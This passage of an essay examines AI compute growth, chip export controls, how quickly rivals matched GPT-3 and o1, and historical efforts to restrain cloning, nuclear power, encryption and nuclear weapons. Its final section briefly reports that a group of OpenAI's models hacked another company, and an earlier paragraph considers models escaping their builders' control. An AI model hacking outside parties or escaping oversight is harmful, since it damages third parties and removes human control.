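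The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. The controls can't explain the whole gap, since China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they have less to spend. But a shortage of chips also makes it harder for them to earn more.

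Some chips reach China despite the export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That is small compared with a year's worldwide spending, so the controls still work despite the smuggling. They have probably done little to reduce the world's total compute, because chips that China can't buy go to other customers while supplies are short. The controls show that a government can decide who gets compute, but slowing growth everywhere would require limits on production, or on purchases in the countries that buy most of the chips.

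Local opposition limits where companies can build. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre, and the developer then pursued a plan to build outside the city. Two utilities also challenged Amazon's plan to take up to 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, arguing that the company would avoid its share of the cost of the grid. By the November 2026 elections, candidates of both parties were campaigning on electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres.

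A single refusal mostly delays a project and moves it elsewhere. Many refusals at once would make the delays a national problem, because sites with a large power connection and permits are already scarce.

### Whether the spending sustains itself

The optimistic view is that companies are spending more because demand for compute exceeds supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not meeting demand, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. On this view, revenue from each generation of models pays for the next, much as chip sales paid for the chip industry's roadmap. In 2024 Epoch AI suggested that investors would be convinced if a model such as GPT-5 brought in more than $20 billion in its first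 year. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $25 billion six months after GPT-5 came out. The potential revenue is also very large, since employers worldwide pay about $60 trillion a year for labour.

Sceptics argue that the spending rests on a belief in returns that may never come. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, compares the build-out to a leveraged buyout, in which investors borrow heavily to buy a company and hope that its earnings will cover the debt. He asks what happens if the price of running AI models falls a hundredfold before the data centres have paid for themselves. Even without such a fall, owners would need $146 billion a year to recover the $730 billion of 2026 spending over five years, before paying for electricity, staff or interest. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of roughly $100 billion in the latest figures for each, and much of that has to cover other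 costs. The cloud companies have other customers and uses for their chips, but they also plan to spend more in 2027.

The shortage of chips is good evidence that people want AI at its current price, but weaker evidence that the investment will pay off. This is because OpenAI sells its services at a loss, so investors are in effect paying for some of the demand. Sceptics will find Anthropic's growth harder to explain away, since its revenue rose about fivefold in half a year, after lenders had already committed much of the money.

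The chip industry also depended on expectations, but its customers got a cheaper product every year, and most of the money came from past sales. AI companies are borrowing against sales several years away, so a disappointing year could cut spending quickly, though compute would keep growing. If annual spending stayed flat at the 2026 level and chips kept improving at the recent rate, the compute that companies bought each year would double every 1.7 years, which is close to the pace of Moore's law but far slower than the five-month doubling that Epoch AI measured for training runs.

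## GPT-3, o1 and the models that followed: whether it mattered who went first

If an AI company closed, its rivals could take over its chips, but they would also need its ideas. So whether any developer is indispensable depends on how soon someone else would have had the same ideas and been willing to fund them. OpenAI went first twice, with GPT-3 in May 2020 and with its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Both times, other companies had something comparable within about a year.

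### How OpenAI got to GPT-3 before Google

Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017. One of them, Noam Shazeer, was already talking about models with a trillion parameters that year, and Google had far more computing power than OpenAI. But it was OpenAI that kept making transformers bigger, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 to GPT-3's 175 billion.

While OpenAI was training GPT-3, David Luan, who led engineering there and later ran Google's work on language models, woke up every day worried that Google would finish first. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he says Google didn't because its researchers each held credits for a share of the chips, so anyone who wanted to do a giant training run had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. OpenAI's managers instead put most of their people and chips behind a few large bets. Luan thinks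 that if Google had given Shazeer half of its AI chips, "they would have destroyed us".

Luan has an obvious interest in saying his old team won through focus, but he has worked on both sides, and the example of Google's chatbot Meena supports his account. Meena came out in January 2020 with 2.6 billion parameters. Patel and Nishball (2023) write in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that it was briefly the best large language model in the world, until GPT-3 arrived with more than 65 times as many parameters. Yet Epoch AI estimates that training Meena took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, a third of what GPT-3 took. Google used that compute to train a small model on more than a hundred passes through the same text. It had enough compute to train something close to GPT-3 but chose to use it differently.

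### The models that followed GPT-3

SCSP's *LLMs Tracker* (2023), from an American think tank, dates many of the models that came next, and Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* gives the sizes of several:

| Model | Developer | Country | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | United States | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | United Kingdom | December 2020 (published a year later) | 280 billion |
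| PanGu-α | Huawei | China | April 2021 | 200 billion |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | South Korea | May 2021 | 204 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | Israel | August 2021 | 178 billion |
| Megatron-Turing | Nvidia and Microsoft | United States | October 2021 | 530 billion |
| OPT | Meta | United States | May 2022 | 175 billion |

Naver's HyperCLOVA, released a year after GPT-3, is a better candidate than Huawei's PanGu-α for the first rival from outside the United States and Britain. Naver used 560 billion tokens and about twice GPT-3's compute. PanGu-α was large enough to qualify on size, but Huawei trained its largest version on only about 40 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. At six operations per parameter per token, that is less than a sixth of GPT-3's compute.

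Deliberately reproducing GPT-3 took longer. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, found that Meta was the first to succeed, after 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, had the same goal but could not get enough chips. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million but Meta only about $1.7 million, mainly because chips had improved by then.

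For most organisations, the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was the price of compute, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers. Google and DeepMind had plenty of compute and engineers, but Cottier concluded that they didn't know how useful such a model would be, or how predictably it would improve with scale, until they learned it from OpenAI.

### How long GPT-3 would have taken without OpenAI

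Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, nobody else would have discovered either for six months. His 90% confidence interval is one to 18 months. He says that many of his conclusions rest more on reasoning and intuition than on hard evidence.

He also estimated that GPT-3 came about 11 months earlier than the field would have expected, with a range of 5 to 17 months. He based this on the trend in training compute and the recollection of a researcher who had trained large models elsewhere.

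Gopher's history fits a delay of that length. DeepMind finished training it seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but Cottier thinks OpenAI had finished GPT-3 in October 2019 and held the paper back, which would put the two models about 14 months apart. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that his colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 then added "an organizational push". Without GPT-3, DeepMind would probably still have built a similar model, perhaps in 2021.

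Irving, however, had come to DeepMind from OpenAI. His account is good evidence that if OpenAI had disappeared in early 2020, large language models would not have been delayed for long. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had founded OpenAI in 2015, because its staff took their confidence in scale to other companies.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The gap was shorter for o1 than for GPT-3. OpenAI released early versions of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model in December. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. R1 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its parameters and run it. Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced a reasoning model on the same day. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed at the end of March and scored slightly higher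 than o1 on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

DeepSeek was therefore a little over four months behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only weeks behind the full version that R1 matched.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users and kept its training method secret, so companies that followed it had to work out more for themselves than those that followed GPT-3. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had published the reward training method it later used for R1. Of all the models discussed here, R1 comes closest to an independent invention. But OpenAI had announced that o1 kept improving with more reward training and more thinking time, so a company deciding whether to spend millions on the same experiment knew that it could work.

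Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long reasoning models would have taken without o1, but the cost of a delay is easier to work out. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Suppose reasoning models had arrived d months late and then improved at the same pace. The best score would have fallen behind at a rate of 8 points a year during the wait, and the lasting delay would be

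d × (14 − 6) / 14 ≈ 0.57d

A six-month wait for reasoning models would have set AI back by about three and a half months. The setback may have been smaller, since developers without these models would have put more money into pretraining.

### How far behind the followers are in 2026

Every model that has led the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. By its measure, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were closer, at about four months behind the best closed models in the first five months of 2026.

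How far behind a model appears to be depends heavily on the tests. When CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it put the model about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the gap was about two months. CAISI's figure is more credible because it fixed its list of tests in advance and included two that are not public. *How far behind are open models?* also found a larger gap on private tests. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident.

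The gap briefly seemed to close in July, when Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular chatbot ranking, at a 40% lower price. But Opus 4.8 had stopped being Anthropic's flagship in June, and the ranking measures user preference, which is a poor guide to performance on the hardest work. In August, the British government's AI institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months. By November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the lag could grow to nine months.

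We can't infer from these lags how long the followers would take on their own. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese developers have saved time through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, though several of the companies deny it. DeepSeek is reportedly finding distillation harder now that American companies are guarding against it. A follower that learns from the leader's answers would slow down if the leader disappeared.

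Chip shortages bias the comparison the other way. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a lack of advanced chips and memory holds Chinese developers back much more than electricity, data or talent. A Chinese company with OpenAI's chips might be less than seven months behind. In any case, the company best placed to replace an American leader is usually another American company. METR's record for the longest time horizon went from Anthropic to OpenAI and back between November 2025 and February 2026, so neither was more than a few months ahead of the other.

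### The argument from simultaneous invention

The idea that inventors are replaceable is more than a century old. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas argued that once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was bound to build a steamboat.

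Robert Merton, another sociologist, took this further in the 1960s. He thought independent multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that only discoveries made once required "special explanation". He argued that many of those would have been multiples too if other scientists hadn't dropped the problem when they read that someone had solved it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply the argument to AI. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate jobs, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply to work there. They write that each technology depends on earlier ones in a "tech tree" that people discover rather than design, and that an invention soon follows once its prerequisites are in place. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 on different sides of the Atlantic. Hans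 von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day.

Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, taxes and professional armies. They conclude that AI able to replace workers entirely is inevitable, and that people can only choose whether to speed up its arrival. They argue that bans on human cloning and restrictions on nuclear power don't show otherwise.

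Their evidence from AI itself is that GPT-4 came soon after it became possible. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute for a model of that level first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They don't show the calculation, but the date is plausible. Nvidia's A100 chip, which came out in 2020, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, and a typical training run achieves a little over a third of that. In three months, one chip would do about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, so GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 22,000 chips. The chips would have cost roughly $300 million, a few per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales that year.

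The same calculation for GPT-3 gives less support to the idea that invention follows automatically. About 1,000 of Nvidia's previous chips, on sale since 2017, could have trained it in three months. By 2018, any large technology company could have bought the hardware and read how to build a transformer. OpenAI did it the following year, and Google, which had invented the transformer, took longer. A gap of a year or two is short in the history of technology, but it ended because one organisation decided to take the risk.

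### What the lists of double discoveries leave out

Hall and Héroult didn't know about each other, but everyone at Naver, AI21 Labs and Meta who worked on these models could read the GPT-3 paper. AI21 Labs made its model just 3 billion parameters larger than OpenAI's, probably not by coincidence. Cottier found that multiple discovery played no significant part in how such models spread. The release dates of the later models therefore show how fast a proven idea spreads, but without GPT-3, another lab might have taken much longer to have the idea.

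Merton would reply that the absence of independent versions of GPT-3 doesn't count against his view, because nobody had a reason to invent it again once it was public. That is a fair reply, but for the same reason the record can't confirm his view in this case.

Lists of inventions have another weakness, which is that they can't include the ones nobody made. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, noticed that such numbers look like the result of chance. If each possible discovery attracts m independent discoverers on average, the share that attracts exactly k is

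P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Under this formula, the ratio of triple discoveries to double ones is m/3. Setting this equal to 51/179 gives an m of about 0.85, so the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes is e^(−0.85), or about 43%. The model is crude, because some discoveries are far easier than others and people may make a missed one later. But it shows how people can make many discoveries simultaneously and still miss many others.

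The formula also suggests that a pioneer is replaceable when m is high. If five groups on average would find an idea independently, the chance that no group finds it is less than 1%. In 2026, with hundreds of billions of dollars and thousands of researchers devoted to improving language models, m is probably high for anything achievable with today's methods. In 2019 only a few organisations could have trained GPT-3, and fewer still believed it was worth doing. A new paradigm that most researchers consider a dead end could be in a similar position now.

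The comparison between civilisations shows even less about timing. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than 2,000 years before it appeared in Mesoamerica, and the Aztecs never used wheeled vehicles. Societies can converge on the same technologies but develop them millennia apart. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, so their argument, like Kelly's about Moore's law, doesn't establish when a technology will arrive.

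### How much delay the loss of OpenAI would have caused

If OpenAI had closed at the start of 2019, the evidence about GPT-3 suggests that the first very large language model would probably have come six to 18 months later. Reasoning models might then have been delayed by a further six months to a year, which by the calculation above adds three to seven months to the overall delay. The two delays would partly overlap, because rivals would have had longer to develop reward training while they waited for larger models. A reasonable guess is that AI would now be about a year behind, though anything from six months to two years is quite possible.

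The delay could have been longer than that. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off much of the investment that pays for today's data centres, and another company might have waited years before offering such a product to the public. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, might not exist. But chips would have kept improving, and a late starter could have caught up cheaply, as Meta did when it reproduced GPT-3 for a seventh of the price.

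If a leading developer closed today, it would probably delay AI progress by only months, because several others are close behind. But even a replaceable company can make a large difference to what exists on a given date, because AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete) grows several-fold each year.

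## Human cloning, nuclear power and encryption: attempts to hold a technology back

If one AI company stops developing AI, the others carry on, so stopping AI would take a decision that binds all of them. The best evidence on whether AI can be stopped comes from earlier technologies that governments and scientists tried to hold back, sometimes successfully.

### Bostrom's conjecture and Mechanize's narrower claim

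Bostrom (2009) gives the broadest version of the claim in *The Future of Humanity* and calls it the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Governments can delay a technology by paying for other research instead, but general progress keeps making the neglected technology easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

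Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it and never do so, even while other research went on. He also points out that people don't necessarily use a capability they have.

Because the conjecture sets no date, a ban that lasted three centuries would not refute it. If the chance that somebody breaks a ban in any given year is p, the chance that the ban survives n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, the ban has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years but less than a 1% chance of lasting 500.

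If p instead falls over time, starting at 2% and halving every ten years, the ban has about a two-thirds chance of lasting forever. Better detection and a stronger taboo lower p, while cheaper equipment raises it.

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, claim more narrowly that societies can't forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, though they can delay or regulate it. Technologies that have good substitutes or bring benefits slowly are easier to give up. This claim is easier to test than Bostrom's, provided we judge how large a technology's advantages are before checking whether societies gave it up.

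### Human cloning

In February 1997 news broke that Scottish researchers had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. They had removed the nucleus from an egg, fused the egg with a body cell from another sheep and given it a jolt of electricity, succeeding after about 250 failed attempts. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, recounts how governments rushed to ban the procedure in humans while several people promised to carry it out. The Raëlians, a religious group who said aliens had told them to clone people, founded a company called Clonaid. After American regulators stopped its work in West Virginia, Clonaid moved to the Bahamas, and in December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl. It never let independent scientists test her, and few people believed it.

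Real progress was slower. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs before it cloned human embryos in 2013, to obtain stem cells rather than babies. In January 2018 a Chinese team reported the first cloned monkeys. About 80 embryos had led to six pregnancies and two live births. Many countries still had no law against cloning a person, yet Greely knew of nobody who had tried since it became feasible, which he called "a real mystery".

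International law doesn't explain this restraint. France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, and *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes the four-year dispute that followed. Some states opposed banning only reproductive cloning because that might seem to approve of cloning embryos for research, while others wanted to do that research and rejected a wider ban. In March 2005 the General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain had outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001 but opposed the declaration to protect its stem-cell research, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, considered a treaty from 2008 to 2011 and dropped the subject without a decision.

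More than 50 countries had banned human cloning by 2007, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*, though the United States had no federal ban. In *Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable* (2007), Tobin, Kuppuswamy and colleagues assessed the options for an international agreement. Brendan Tobin told the news agency IPS that human clones were "absolutely inevitable" and would probably be sharing the planet with us soon. Almost twenty years later, there is still no binding worldwide ban, and nobody has credibly reported a human clone.

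The most likely reason no one is known to have cloned a human is that few people with the necessary skills wanted to. In Vice's *20 years after Dolly the sheep we're no closer to cloning humans*, the bioethicist Alta Charo says that the procedure is too inefficient and error-prone to be worthwhile. Stem-cell researchers found a substitute in 2006 and 2007, when they learned to turn ordinary skin cells into stem cells without making an embryo. The risk to a scientist's career is also large. He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, received a three-year prison sentence. Restrictions on gene editing, a related field, are still tightening, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) shows.

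Barnett and colleagues accept cloning as a counterexample but reasonably say we can learn little from it, since a clone would take decades to give anyone an advantage and the technology has existed for only about a generation. Cloning shows that a technology can be held back without a treaty when hardly anyone wants it, but many governments and companies want AGI.

### Nuclear power

Several countries have slowed or abandoned nuclear power, though nobody has tried to ban it worldwide. American utilities ordered reactors eagerly until the mid-1970s, when construction costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 brought stricter regulation and more public opposition. Utilities eventually cancelled more than a hundred orders. The two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion,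 over twice the original estimate.

Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, and shut the last three in April 2023. In 1974, after the oil crisis, France began a programme that gave it more than 50 reactors, which now supply about two-thirds of its electricity. China has built dozens of reactors since 2000.

Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power do the same job for a similar price. Their argument fits the history well, and restraint also weakens when substitutes become scarce. In 2024, as data centres competed for electricity, Microsoft agreed to buy power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The plant's owner had closed the reactor because it was unprofitable and now planned to restart it.

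One country's restraint did nothing to stop another, which is the more worrying part of this history for AI. Germany could close its reactors without caring much how many China built, because a Chinese power station doesn't threaten German ones. Governments that fear falling behind in AI can't so easily ignore what other countries build.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. At the start of the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP that let anyone encrypt email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

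In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of every key. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption and block the government's access. Hardly anyone bought the chip. Export rules restricted the encryption program PGP, but its supporters printed the source code as a book, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

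The export rules hurt American companies too. For years, web browsers for export generally had to use 40-bit keys, which have only 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible values. A French researcher broke one in eight days in 1995. The American versions used 128-bit keys, which would take 2⁸⁸ times as long to try in full. Foreign customers had good reason to buy from someone else, and online shops everywhere needed the stronger version. In January 2000 the US government dropped most of its export limits.

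Barnett and colleagues say efforts to restrict encryption collapsed within five years. That is true of the Clipper Chip, but the main export limits lasted through most of the 1990s. Still, the limits failed to keep strong encryption from spreading, because the software cost nothing to copy and officials had no way to count the copies.

### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues think the true test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons. They argue that many countries built and stockpiled nuclear weapons, despite international efforts to stop their spread, because they are vastly more powerful than conventional weapons.

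Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than people once expected. Gwern Branwen, who later wrote "The Scaling Hypothesis", notes in *Slowing Moore's Law* that people at the start of the nuclear age generally thought the weapons would inevitably keep spreading. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. The usual count today is nine, including Israel, which has never confirmed that it has any. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Dozens of other countries could probably have built a bomb by now if they had decided to.

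The basic design of a nuclear bomb is no longer much of a secret, but the material is hard to make. Producing enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes large, specialised plants, which inspectors and spy satellites have a reasonable chance of finding. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. American protection also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan a partial substitute for having their own.

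Most countries have forgone nuclear weapons, which counts against the idea that nobody can forgo a technology with an overwhelming military advantage. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty came too late to stop the great powers. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused and had tested its own bomb by 1949. For AGI to exist, only one developer has to build it. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that governments can limit how many countries have a technology, but not that they can stop the first one from getting it.

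### What separated the outcomes

| | Substitutes | Advantage | Suppliers | Detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Fertility treatment, stem cells from skin | Small, after decades | A few skilled laboratories | Hard before a birth | No known human clone |
| Nuclear power | Coal, gas, hydro, wind, solar | Moderate, after years of building | A few reactor builders | Very easy | Slowed in some countries |
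| Encryption | None for online trade | Large and immediate | Any good programmer | Very hard | Limits collapsed |
| Nuclear weapons | Partly, an ally's protection | Very large, within years | A few states with the material | Fairly easy | Nine states |

Four cases are too few to work out how much each factor matters, but comparing them shows that the outcome depends on more than the size of the advantage, the factor Mechanize's argument relies on most. Encryption and nuclear weapons both offered large advantages. Restraint failed for encryption, which anyone could copy in secret, but did much better for nuclear weapons, which required rare material and visible plants. Cloning would be fairly easy to hide, yet nobody seems to have done it, so weak demand can be enough to hold a technology back even when detection is poor.

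Mechanize also cites censorship of the printing press and Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery as failed attempts at control. In both cases, as with encryption, governments tried to stop the spread of something that already existed. AGI does not exist yet, so preventing it would mean stopping people from building the first one. That could be easier because there is nothing to copy or smuggle, or harder because nobody knows exactly what to ban.

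### Replies to Mechanize

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago compares Mechanize's view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. He argues that the view is unfalsifiable because its defenders can call a technology's advantage decisive if people develop it and not decisive if they don't. This is a real risk, but defenders can avoid it by naming decisive technologies in advance, as Barnett and colleagues did with nuclear weapons. The evidence supports their claim only in part.

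Drago also gives examples of people steering technology. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before either could compete with fossil fuels, and the United States reached the Moon decades earlier than it would have through the market alone. These examples show that people can speed up a technology, which is easier than holding one back because it doesn't require stopping rivals from building it. They are most relevant to Drago's own proposal to develop AI that helps workers before AI that replaces them.

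He adds that AI depends on a small number of talented people, noting that Meta reportedly raised a billion-dollar offer to one researcher by half. If enough of them refused to build AI that replaces workers, progress would slow. He suspects that Mechanize calls its goal inevitable partly because it needs to recruit such people. Drago has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs.

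Other critics argue that one person can change the course of history. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false. His decision may have prevented a nuclear war, but it concerned the use of a technology that already existed. Others concede the disputed point, that automation is inevitable, but argue that people can still choose who owns it and who benefits. Those choices may matter more than when it arrives.

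### Grace on restraint and races

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, had already challenged the assumption that restraint is unusual in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear power, gene drives, geoengineering and many kinds of medical research. The US drug regulator kept strep A vaccines out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A kills about 500,000 people a year. Even without opposition, people can be slow to adopt a valuable technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

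The list is strong evidence that societies often slow technologies down, but weaker evidence that they can stop one, since most of the items went ahead somewhere. Fracking, for example, is on the list, and it made the United States the world's largest oil producer.

Grace also argues that AI need not be an arms race. In her simplest game, each of two players decides whether to build a weapon, which costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's possessions, worth 10. Whatever the other does, building pays. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a probability d that both players lose everything. The expected results for one player are then:

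| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20d | −1 − 10d |

If the other player holds back, building is the better choice only when d is below 45%. If the other player builds, that threshold rises to 90%. At 50%, the value Grace uses, each player should do whatever the other does, so two players who trust each other can both hold back.

These thresholds depend on invented numbers, as Grace acknowledges. Human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as bearing the cost of building AI. If the loss from disaster is 100 instead of 10, a player who expects the other to hold back should do the same once d exceeds about 8%. But a player who expects the other to build should still build until d reaches 90%, because holding back would no longer prevent the disaster. Greater fear of AI therefore makes mutual restraint easier to maintain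 but does little to end a race that has already begun. Ending a race requires each side to have a way to check what the other is doing.

Grace thinks holding a technology back doesn't always take a treaty. Countries with very different cultures have often settled on similar rules, as with human cloning, because they had similar worries or copied one another. It is less clear that informal norms would be enough for AI, where a single company that ignored them could gain a great deal.

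### Whether anyone could have slowed Moore's law

*Slowing Moore's Law*, written mostly in 2012, covers whether governments could hold back computing. Gwern starts by arguing that the law's long survival is weak evidence that it is robust, because nobody had seriously tried to stop it. Governments had instead subsidised chip research, and the main chip-making countries had avoided major wars.

Chip factories are the weak point. In 2012 fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. The cost of a leading factory rose from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010 and has kept rising since. In December 2010 a power failure of less than a tenth of a second at a Toshiba memory factory cut the world's output of flash memory for the quarter by 7.5%. In October 2011 floods in Thailand hit an area that made a quarter of the world's hard drives, and one large buyer waited two years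 for prices to return to their earlier level.

Gwern thinks a secret chip factory would be very hard to run, because a modern one can use 60 megawatts of power and needs enormous clean rooms. To continue Moore's law, a country that defied a ban would also have to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip, which would require new machines and more money with each generation. Newcomers to nuclear weapons have mostly built crude bombs, which Gwern takes as further evidence that governments can suppress the most advanced technology more easily than designs that are decades old.

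The political obstacles are greater. Gwern doubted that China would join such an agreement, since its government depends on economic growth and distrusts rules it sees as Western. He was also almost certain that no country would bomb chip factories to delay AI, because the United States had not attacked the Soviet Union to keep it from getting nuclear weapons, even though the case for doing so was clearer.

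Gwern was mainly discussing how to delay the simulation of human brains, which needs enormous computing power. He thought AGI written from scratch might need much less. Today's AI needs huge numbers of chips, so the argument fits it better than he expected. *Putting speed limits on silicon chips*, a later proposal from Tech Policy Press, would cap how many transistors companies can pack onto a chip, partly to save energy and let new firms compete.

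### How the four factors apply to frontier models

AGI would have no full substitute, since by definition it could do nearly all intellectual work. But a country that agreed to stop would still have the models of 2026, which already provide some of the benefits. Going further seems to offer a large advantage quickly, because AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, and a lead in research could become a military lead. Most governments don't currently expect the next models to escape their builders' control. If the builders themselves came to believe this was likely, the expected advantage could become a loss, as in Grace's game.

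The other two factors favour control. Frontier models depend on a handful of chip suppliers and on data centres that, as Sastry and colleagues argued, are hard to hide. The 32,000 H100 chips that could do 10²⁶ operations in three months would draw about 54 megawatts, at 1,700 watts per chip. In this respect, training a frontier model looks more like enriching uranium than writing encryption software.

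Better methods erode this advantage. If the compute needed to reach a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, after three years the same model would take 1/216 as much. About 150 chips, drawing roughly 250 kilowatts, could train it in three months, and a group could hide them in an ordinary office building. To keep that ability out of reach, governments would have to lower the legal limit on training compute sixfold every year. However, methods would probably improve more slowly under a strict limit, because researchers would have less compute for testing them.

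A finished model is much harder to control than its training run. Its parameters are a file, so once a company publishes them or a thief copies them, a government has the same problem it had with PGP. Controls therefore have to be in place before training, and every country able to train such a model has to accept them. Nuclear inspectors have shown that governments can check on rivals they don't trust, but inspections began only after several countries had the bomb.

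## The attempt to slow frontier AI in 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that nobody could stop AI or even slow it down much. In September he wrote that the industry had to slow down. In the months between, AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a group of OpenAI's models had hacked another company.

### What Amodei wrote in January

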